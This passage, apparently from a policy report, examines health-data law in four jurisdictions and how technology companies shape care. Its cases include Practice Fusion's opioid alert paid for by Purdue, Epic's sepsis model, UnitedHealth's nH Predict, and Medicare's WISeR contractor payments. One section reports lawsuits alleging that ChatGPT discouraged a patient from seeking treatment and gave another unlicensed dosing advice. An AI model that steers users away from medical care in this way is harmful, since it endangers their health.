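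Britain also has a rule that Congress could copy. Since 2018, it has been a crime there to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the controller's permission, though researchers have a defence if they were testing whether the protection works and report what they find.

### China

China relies more heavily on consent. Its Personal Information Protection Law classes medical and health information as sensitive and requires "separate consent", so a general agreement to a hospital's terms is not enough. Tian and Ning think this uniform rule suits medical AI poorly, because a developer often doesn't know at the outset every purpose it will use a record for. They propose stricter consent for riskier uses, and systems that let patients change their choices over time.

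China has no dedicated law on health information, and its laws, standards and guidelines define the term in different ways. Its medical laws place duties mainly on hospitals and doctors, and are poorly suited to algorithm developers and cloud companies. Its general data laws do apply to those companies, but mostly as broad principles.

China also restricts exports of health data. A company generally has to pass a government security assessment to export sensitive information on 10,000 or more people within a year. The US Justice Department restricts sales of health data to buyers linked to China, using a similar threshold.

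### How do the systems compare?

| | What counts as identifiable | Is consent needed? | How companies get access | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (HIPAA) | Data that meet neither Safe Harbor nor Expert Determination | Not for care, hospital operations or de-identified data; usually for selling PHI | Contract with a hospital, or purchase of de-identified data | About $2 million a year for repeated breaches of one rule |
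| European Union | Data that someone could link to a person by means reasonably likely to be used | Explicit consent or another exception; opt-out in the Health Data Space | Agreement with a hospital; permits from 2029 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Britain | Much the same as in the EU | As in the EU, plus a justification under the duty of confidentiality | Agreement with an NHS body or approved research access | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
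| China | Data relating to an identifiable person, unless irreversibly anonymised | Separate consent | Usually through hospitals, with limits on exports | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |

In the EU and Britain, the higher of the two figures applies. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum.

From 2029, European law will require hospitals to supply their records to technology companies that have a permit. HIPAA has no such requirement, so an American hospital can refuse.

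## How do technology companies influence medical decisions and the delivery of care?

A technology company can affect which treatment a patient gets even if it obeys every law on patient records. It may write the alerts that doctors see on their screens or help an insurer decide whether to pay, and some patients ask the company's chatbot for advice before they see a doctor.

### Alerts that a drug company paid for

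Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. The best-documented abuse of such software took place at Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, and involved no machine learning. The company gave its record software to tens of thousands of clinicians for free, and drug companies paid it to create alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes a pain alert that the company built for an opioid maker. In later charges, the department identified the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin.

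Doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, which worried Purdue. In 2015 Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Purdue agreed to pay about $960,000, and its marketing staff helped design the alert.

The software first prompted doctors to record a pain score. If a patient had chronic pain or repeated high scores, it suggested a longer questionnaire and then a treatment plan, with a menu of nine options. One option was opioid therapy, including the extended-release type that Purdue sold. The menu displayed this option as prominently as physical therapy or ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. While the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer other treatments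 for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any. Staff at both companies read this advice but did not include it in the alert.

Practice Fusion's menu named no brand, and doctors could pick another option or ignore the alert. But an alert can be profitable even if doctors nearly always ignore it. These alerts appeared for 7.5 million patients in less than five months, and changing the treatment of one in 2,700 of them would have been enough to reach the sales estimate.

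The alerts ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference, because they appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway.

Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*). The case was the first criminal action against a health-record vendor (Bricker Graydon, *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*). None of Practice Fusion's executives faced prosecution, according to *Health Care Software Firm Fined $145M in Opioid Scheme With Drug Companies* (Mann, 2020).

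The same technology could have protected patients. The two companies first discussed an alert to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, and Mann reports that Purdue rejected a plan to include addiction warnings. Prosecutors could at least compare the finished menu with medical guidelines, but if a sponsor influenced how a developer trained a model to rank treatments, investigators might see nothing plainly wrong on the screen.

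### The company that runs the record system

Companies that sell electronic health record software can influence care because they decide which predictive models come with it and where the results appear. One of them, Epic, supplied about 42% of American acute-care hospitals at the end of 2024, according to the research firm KLAS. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their record vendor, and only 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own patients.

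Epic's sepsis model shows why independent testing matters. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of flagged patients had it.

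The model mostly identified patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, which made it look more accurate than it was. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 when they counted just those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

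In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital suggests that the model can help in the right setting. Emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for other patients (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). The trial had only 598 patients, but unlike the Michigan studies, it measured how the alerts affected care.

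In 2022 Epic revised the model so that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use, and it now relies less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required vendors of certified record software to tell customers how they trained and tested their predictive models. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping that requirement.

Epic also competes with companies that need access to its software. In August 2025 it announced its own note-taking tool, built with Microsoft, although it had earlier promoted Abridge's as a partner product. Clinicians dislike switching between programs, so hospitals have good reason to prefer the built-in tool and may pass over a better product from another company. Rivals can still connect to Epic's software, as ChatGPT for Healthcare has done.

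### An algorithm for ending nursing care

An insurer can affect treatment by refusing to pay for it. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which makes software called nH Predict. The software compares a patient with millions of earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the software to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin) reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. All had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans.

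UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the software as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. But the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction. If that is accurate, an employee who disagreed with the software had little freedom to depart from its prediction.

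The complaint also says that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. It says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower. But if very few people appeal, most wrong denials will stand.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract by letting software replace medical judgement. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer has since had to hand over internal information. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

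### Paying contractors for denials

Traditional Medicare rarely requires approval before treatment (prior authorisation). In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR, which requires such approval in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services hired private companies, mostly technology firms, to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI.

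There is a reasonable case for such reviews. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), which is critical of WISeR, acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order too many. Software could also speed up simple approvals. According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), some private plans told the agency that they approved requests almost instantly when the medical criteria were very clear.

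The contractors' pay is harder to defend. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets the payment for each refusal that stands at

P = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where B is Medicare's typical spending when a patient in that area has the procedure, d is the share of claims for it that Medicare was already refusing as unnecessary in 2025, and q is a quality multiplier of 1.00, 0.95 or 0.90. If B is $2,000 and d is 10%, the contractor earns $450 for a refusal with top quality scores and $405 with the worst. It earns nothing for an approval.

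The contractor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and it is approved, or if Medicare pays after an appeal. This weakens the incentive to refuse requests wrongly but may not remove it. If doctors got 60% of wrong refusals reversed, each wrong refusal would still earn the contractor $180 on average, before the cost of handling resubmissions.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like at the contractor's expense. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. Contractors must also exempt doctors who have submitted at least ten requests and had 90% approved. The safeguards could work if audits are frequent and strict, but the automatic deduction for poor quality is at most 10%.

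In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson reports that early problems led the agency to send warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The letter to Washington State's contractor mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the contractor was following the rules. New Jersey's contractor took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes.

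*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. These accounts show that delays occurred, but not how many patients lost care they needed.

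The first study of WISeR's effects, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, used Epic's Cosmos records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The reduction in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

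The researchers could not tell whether the patients had needed the treatment. They also measured the effect of requiring approval, whether or not AI was involved, so human reviewers might have produced the same drop. Congress has left the programme running. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it, though opponents may try to block its funding when the current spending law expires on 11 December.

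### Who pays for doctors' reference tools?

Doctors look things up between patients, so the company that supplies the answers can influence thousands of prescriptions. Investors valued one such company, OpenEvidence, at $12 billion in January 2026. Its service is free because advertisers, including drug companies, pay for it. Its rival UpToDate charges hospitals and doctors a subscription and carries no advertising.

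OpenEvidence says it keeps advertising separate from its answers, but outsiders do not seem to have published a test of this. Researchers could ask the same questions before and after a drug company starts an advertising campaign, and check whether the advertised product appears more often or in more favourable terms.

Advertising can also influence doctors even when the answers they receive are unbiased. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that letting a sponsor shape clinical decisions had "legal implications", and contrasted this with a banner that could "influence prescribing behavior". The difference matters legally, but in both cases the drug company pays to reach doctors while they are choosing a treatment. Medical journals have carried drug advertisements for generations, but a printed journal cannot match them to the question a doctor has just asked.

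A subscription removes the advertiser's influence, but many clinicians in small practices or poor countries can't afford one. Their realistic alternative to a free tool may be an ordinary web search, which also carries advertising.

### Chatbots as the first point of contact

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. A chatbot's answers can influence whether they see a doctor.

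Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He says that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that preceded a blood clot in his lung. He argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

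David Rosenthal of Washington State makes a similar claim in a suit reported in October. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. No court has ruled on either man's allegations.

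OpenAI's defence is strongest for general questions, which people have long taken to books and websites. It is weaker when the chatbot discusses one person's symptoms and recommends what that person should do, particularly now that the company invites users to connect their medical records. Even if a court accepted that the advice was medical, it could still find that the advice did not cause the injury, because a patient with mild symptoms might have stayed at home anyway.

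A chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can still give poor help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Three chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

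### Does patient data give companies more influence?

Exclusive access to patient data could make technology companies steadily more powerful. A company with more patient records can train a better model, which attracts more hospitals, which contribute more records. Smaller rivals would fall further behind, even if they had better ideas.

Epic comes closest to this pattern because only contributors can use its Cosmos database, and its models improve with more data. nH Predict also depends on a large set of past cases that a new competitor would struggle to assemble.

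Other evidence suggests that the advantage of having more records is limited. Epic had far more access to hospital records than most companies when it sold its first sepsis model, but the model still did poorly in Michigan. Delphi-2M, a model similar to Epic's newer ones, was trained on data from about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research collection open to approved scientists. Each additional million records also tends to improve a model less than the previous million.

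General language models, which learn from published text, depend even less on hospital records. Buckley and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal. Llama's suggestions included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases and GPT-4's in 64%. A hospital can run a downloadable model on its own machines and adapt it to its patients without giving their records to a technology company.

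Control of the record system probably matters more than the size of the dataset. Most hospitals in Nong and colleagues' survey used their vendor's models, and the sepsis model spread widely even though it wasn't accurate. A rival with an open model still has to connect it to the hospital's software and persuade busy clinicians to use it. Changing the record system is slow and expensive, as the NHS is finding with Palantir's platform. The loop may therefore depend more on how hard it is for hospitals to switch vendors than on better predictions.

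### How far do clinicians follow the software?

Clinicians ignore much of the advice they get from software. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right.

Doctors can be much more trusting when software offers a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

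| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the software's suggestion was wrong. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment, where a mistake could not hurt anyone, so they may have been less careful than usual.

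Showing doctors the reasons for a model's suggestion may not protect them from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased model. The biased advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm. American law relies on clinicians to check some software themselves. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the FDA generally does not regulate decision-support software as a medical device if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

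Doctors' skills may also fade when software does part of their work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients were not randomly assigned and the doctors' workload may have changed, so the tool might not explain the whole drop. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study doesn't show what happens to trainees who have always had the tool.

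Many clinicians worry that relying on AI could weaken their skills. Martínez-Martínez, Martínez-Alfonso and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, reviewed interviews and similar studies with 316 patients and health workers. One worker's greatest fear was that "you lose your critical thinking" when a screen tells you what to do. Others saw AI as a partner that could save them time. The review covered opinions about what might happen and did not measure anyone's skills.

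### Care without the software

The case for medical AI rests on trials in which patients did better or clinicians made fewer mistakes. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening in more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Final results in January 2026 showed that slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancers between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the results suggest that the lighter workload did not cause more missed cancers.

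OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested a tool that warns clinicians during a visit about possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI helped to run the study and has an interest in the result.

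Doctors without software make serious errors too. One widely quoted estimate, which other researchers dispute, is that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. Companies influence doctors' decisions as well. Purdue also paid doctors speaking fees that were meant to get them to write more prescriptions, according to the charges against it. DeJong and colleagues (2016) studied the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors and found that those who had accepted even one meal from a drug company prescribed more of the drug it was promoting. Most of the meals cost less than $20. The doctors may have liked the drug before they accepted the meal.

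Influence through software differs from a sales visit mainly in scale and visibility. A sales representative has to visit doctors one at a time, and the doctors know which company is buying them lunch. Practice Fusion's alert reached 97,000 clinicians within five months and looked like neutral medical advice. But the alert also left a complete record of what each clinician saw, which helped prosecutors. It would be impossible to reconstruct such a record for 97,000 sales conversations.

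### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

In most cases the clinician is legally responsible for medical decisions made with software. In American malpractice law, a doctor must show the skill and care of a reasonably competent colleague in the same specialty, and using software does not change this. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, point out that surgeons may be negligent if they follow a flawed recommendation, or if they ignore one that was better than their own judgement.

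A hospital may also be liable if it chose the software carelessly or failed to monitor it. A developer may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn about a known weakness. Patients will often find it easier to sue the doctor, because proving a defect in a model may require expert help and access to its training data. As a result, a doctor who was also unable to inspect the model may have to pay for the developer's mistake.

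The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make it easier to sue developers, because it treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

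These principles don't cover every kind of influence well. Practice Fusion broke a law against kickbacks, and its settlement paid governments rather than patients who had become addicted. The families suing UnitedHealth are relying on their insurance contracts because the company did not treat anyone. With chatbots, no clinician stands between the company and the patient, so OpenAI can't argue that a doctor made the final decision, although it can argue that the user did.

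## Should patients be asked before companies use their records?

A court may compensate a patient harmed by software, but a company may have had her record for years by then. American hospitals can de-identify a patient's chart and sell it without asking her, and under Europe's new system patients who object will have to opt out. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 243 articles and lists several open questions, including who should own health data, whether people have a duty to share it, and how consent could work when a project covers a whole population.

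### Consent for each new use

Murdoch wanted companies to ask patients again, electronically, whenever they had a new use for the data. Only this arrangement lets patients say what they want before their data are transferred. For example, Anna might get a message on her phone saying that a company wanted her chest scan for a commercial product. She could refuse and still let a university use it.

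A hospital won't find out much about a patient's wishes if she taps "agree" without reading. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) had 543 students sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over a first-born child as payment. Almost all of them missed it. Patients may take more care over medical records, but a large hospital could send them dozens of requests a year. Patients could instead set standing preferences, though somebody would still have to classify each project honestly. For example, a patient could allow all university research, refuse any use of her doctors' notes, and ask to be contacted only about projects involving companies.

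Refusals can also skew the data. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies in which researchers had asked patients for permission to use their records. About two-thirds agreed, and they often differed from the others in age, income or health, though not in a consistent direction. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients drink heavily, and 40% of them agree to share their records, compared with 80% of everyone else. Heavy drinkers then make up

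0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 5.3%

of the records. A model trained on these records would see heavy drinking as about half as common as it is, and adding more hospitals with the same pattern of refusals would not help. Researchers can correct for this if they know who refused, but patients often have reasons that no database contains. On the other hand, hospital records are already skewed towards people who can get care, and researchers use them anyway.

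Murdoch suggested filling the gaps with synthetic data, which would keep a system running after some patients withdrew. But a generator can't supply information found only in the records of people who refused, and it may copy the records of patients who stayed.

Consent doesn't keep data safe. Everyone in UK Biobank volunteered, but in April 2026 sellers on Chinese e-commerce sites advertised de-identified data about its participants, according to *Biobank's volunteer health data breach prompts UK data protection inquiries* (Figueiredo, 2026). The British government said it had no evidence that anyone had bought the data.

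### A right to opt out

An opt-out system keeps far more records than a consent system, which must exclude everyone who never replies. England has had a national opt-out for the use of patient records in research and planning since 2018.

A low opt-out rate is poor evidence that everyone else agrees to the use of their records. Fewer than 1% of people in England had opted out before 2021, when the government planned a new collection of family doctors' records. The publicity pushed the rate above 5%, according to the minister's letter that Stanciuc reports. That rise, of roughly 2.3 million people, was nearly 40 times the one that the minister linked to mistrust of Palantir in 2026. Some of those who opted out in 2021 objected only to the new plan, but many may not have known before that they could refuse.

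Patients who opt out may misunderstand what they have refused, because as of June 2026 the opt-out did not cover Palantir's platform. Hospital trusts can decline to use the platform, but their patients cannot opt out of it (Mathieson, 2026, *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform*).

Better information would answer much of this objection. The campaign group medConfidential wants the NHS App to show patients every project that uses their data. In a submission on AI policy, medConfidential (2026) asked why an organisation that claims public support would fear giving people the tools to withdraw it. Researchers have one legitimate fear, that a wave of opt-outs could remove too many patients with a rare disease. But if 5% of patients opted out, spread evenly across the population, a study of 200 such patients would lose ten. The loss becomes serious when the people who leave have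 something in common, as they might if one community distrusted the company involved.

### Approval by a public body

A public body can spend weeks considering a question that a patient would answer in seconds. It can also demand evidence about privacy, keep the data in a secure environment and include every patient's records. The danger is that its members come to share the aims of the people whose projects they approve, or are running those projects themselves.

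Foresight, a model of patient histories similar to Epic's, is a useful test because its terms were stricter than those of most deals with companies. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a dataset of more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and medicines, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon's cloud business and the data company Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its output. According to a researcher's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), the companies also could not influence the research questions.

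The researchers had a good reason to want everyone's data. Pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* quotes Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, as saying that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. A model trained on few such patients' records will probably predict their health less well.

### How Foresight got its approval

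The family doctors' records in the dataset came from a collection that the NHS had set up for Covid-19 research. Health Data Research UK, a research charity, led the programme that used them. *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a written answer to the House of Lords, explains that the programme's own oversight committee, which included someone from the NHS's data body, approved each project. Independent advisers reviewed the overall agreement several times but did not review individual projects such as Foresight. A group representing family doctors last advised on the agreement in July 2021, and Foresight began in 2023.

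The researchers announced the project in May 2025. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent family doctors (GPs), wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Besides their professional interest, the doctors also had a legal one, because each GP practice is the controller of its patients' records and decides what to share, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*.

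The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the privacy regulator, the ICO. NHS England paused the project on 29 May while its data protection officer reviewed it. It told Pulse that patient privacy was central to the project and that strict controls were in place (*NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*).

Much of the dispute was about whether Foresight was Covid research. Its official title referred to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and studying heart attacks after Covid is a reasonable use of the data. But the launch publicity described a model that could predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported at the launch that the project was limited to Covid research, so medConfidential's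 *The Adolescent Health Study* is not quite fair when it says the researchers barely mentioned this limit until people complained. However, NHS England's account lists going beyond Covid research among the team's aims. Doctors who had shared records for an emergency could reasonably want a say in any wider use.

Patients could only partly opt out of Foresight. The researchers excluded the GP records of people who had told their practice not to share them, but according to ZME Science, those people's hospital and vaccination records could still be included. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out because pandemic research was exempt from it. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, accepts that exemption for real pandemic research but disputes that Foresight qualified.

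According to the complaint, independent advisers reviewed the programme's other pending projects in June 2025 and declined to support most of them, although the oversight committee had already approved them all. Some of the problems may have been poor paperwork, since the teams were later allowed to rewrite their applications. Even so, the result suggests that the programme reviewed its own projects less strictly than outsiders did.

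### Where Foresight stands now

Foresight was still on hold in autumn 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has submitted it to the normal approval process and that the ICO's report does not seem to be public. The group says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld some of it, according to its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

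The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to passages that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model and run early tests before the pause, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well Foresight works, or what patients have lost during the pause. The government has meanwhile allowed wider use of the Covid collection, so a new application might not have to argue that the project is about Covid.

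The case supports the worry about captured committees, though no one has reported harm to a patient and NHS England says the data and model never left its environment. Asking 57 million people for consent would have been a huge task, but consulting the family doctors' advisory group would have taken only a meeting, and NHS England had said it did this for applications involving GP data. The doctors could make NHS England respond partly because they control the records. Ali describes a proposal to shift that control from clinicians to politicians, which would weaken this check.

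### Do patients owe their data?

Every patient benefits from earlier patients' records. Doctors know how to treat a clot in Anna's lung because researchers studied people who had one before her. If she accepts that treatment but refuses to share her own records, she benefits from other people's contributions without making one herself. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a former diabetes doctor from HDR UK said that joining up patients' records had helped to halve amputations in four years and cut blindness by 40%.

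Those patients' data improved their own care, which most people would welcome, so the example is little help in deciding whether patients have a duty to supply companies. Anna may owe something to future patients without owing anything to a company's shareholders. She also can't know in advance how contributing her records will affect her. The records easiest to detect in a trained model often belong to patients with unusual conditions, so a duty that applied equally to everyone would put those patients at greater risk.

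Defenders of the duty can reply that future patients often get new treatments, such as medicines, from companies. They can also compare the duty to tax, which people pay even when they dislike some of the spending. But taxpayers can vote out the government that spends their money, and patients have no such power over a software company. The argument is most convincing for research in a secure environment whose results everyone can use, and much weaker for a scribe vendor that wants recordings to improve its own product.

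### A share of the profits

If companies profit from public records, the public might reasonably expect something back. David Strain, who chairs the British Medical Association's board of science, argues in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* that the NHS should not become "a publicly funded data generator for privately controlled intelligence platforms".

Paying patients individually would achieve little. Suppose a company made $50 million from a model trained on the records of 172 million patients, as many as Epic used for its latest model, and gave them a tenth of it. Each patient would get about three cents. Companies could pay more for rare records, but this would put the most pressure on poor patients to sell their privacy.

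A payment to the health service makes more sense, either in money or as a lower price for the finished product. Hospitals have tried taking shares and royalties, with poor results at Sensyne. A guaranteed discount is less risky, though it is worth nothing if the product fails.

Profit-sharing also worsens the problem of captured committees, because a hospital that earns royalties from a project has a reason to approve it and overlook its risks. Health services could reduce this conflict of interest by having one body negotiate the price and another, with no stake in the income, decide whether the project goes ahead.

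### Can a patient withdraw after training?

A developer can remove a person's record from a trained model like Foresight by training it again without the record, so ZME Science goes too far in saying that removal is impossible. Retraining after each withdrawal would be unrealistically expensive, but a developer that retrains every year anyway could leave out everyone who had withdrawn since the last version.

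*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the records into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If there are ten groups, removing Anna means retraining only one of the ten models. But if 100 people withdrew at once, all ten models would almost certainly need retraining. Each model also learns from fewer patients, which can make it less accurate.

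Strong differential privacy would leave less of Anna's record in the model to remove, but it wouldn't address her objection if she never wanted to help the company.

Withdrawing consent has the most effect while an accountable organisation still controls the model. NHS England could delete every copy of Foresight because the model has stayed in its secure environment. It could no longer do so if it released the weights, so before asking for consent, developers should tell patients whether they plan to release them.

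### What people say and what they do

In the 2018 survey of 4,000 American adults that Murdoch cites, only 11% were willing to share health data with technology companies, compared with 72% who would share it with physicians. In the same survey, 31% were "somewhat confident" or "confident" in technology companies' data security. The question about sharing did not describe a particular project, its safeguards or its possible benefits.

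People can sound much more willing to share health data with companies when they are told the purpose. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, 54% of about 2,000 people in Britain said they would support companies having access to their health data for health research, and 26% were opposed. Britain has a different health system, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but support for companies clearly isn't fixed at 11%.

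Distrust extends to hospitals. In a survey of 2,039 American adults, 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly (Nong and Platt, 2025). *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a newer American survey that Ipsos ran for Wolters Kluwer. People were less willing to use AI for healthcare if it needed their personal data, and about 89% said its answers needed human oversight. Fewer than a third used AI to find a doctor, deal with insurance or plan a diet. The report on the survey attributes this to a lack of trust, but some people may simply not have needed that help. The findings also suit Wolters Kluwer, because human experts write and edit its reference tool, UpToDate.

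In the same survey, 40% of people used AI at least once a day, and many people ask chatbots about their health. They can do this and still mean what they tell pollsters, because they choose what to type into a chatbot and get an answer within seconds. When a hospital sends a company a patient's whole chart, the patient has no say in what is shared and may not benefit. Some users also don't realise that HIPAA doesn't cover the chatbot, so their use of it is weak evidence of informed consent.

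Many people will give a technology company sensitive information when they can see what they get for it, as their use of chatbots shows. A hospital could therefore learn more by asking its patients about a specific project than by relying on a general poll or a low opt-out rate. Before letting a scribe vendor train on recordings, for example, it could explain the plan to only a few hundred randomly chosen patients and ask if they object. If most objected, the hospital would have good reason to refuse the vendor, or at least to require each patient's permission.
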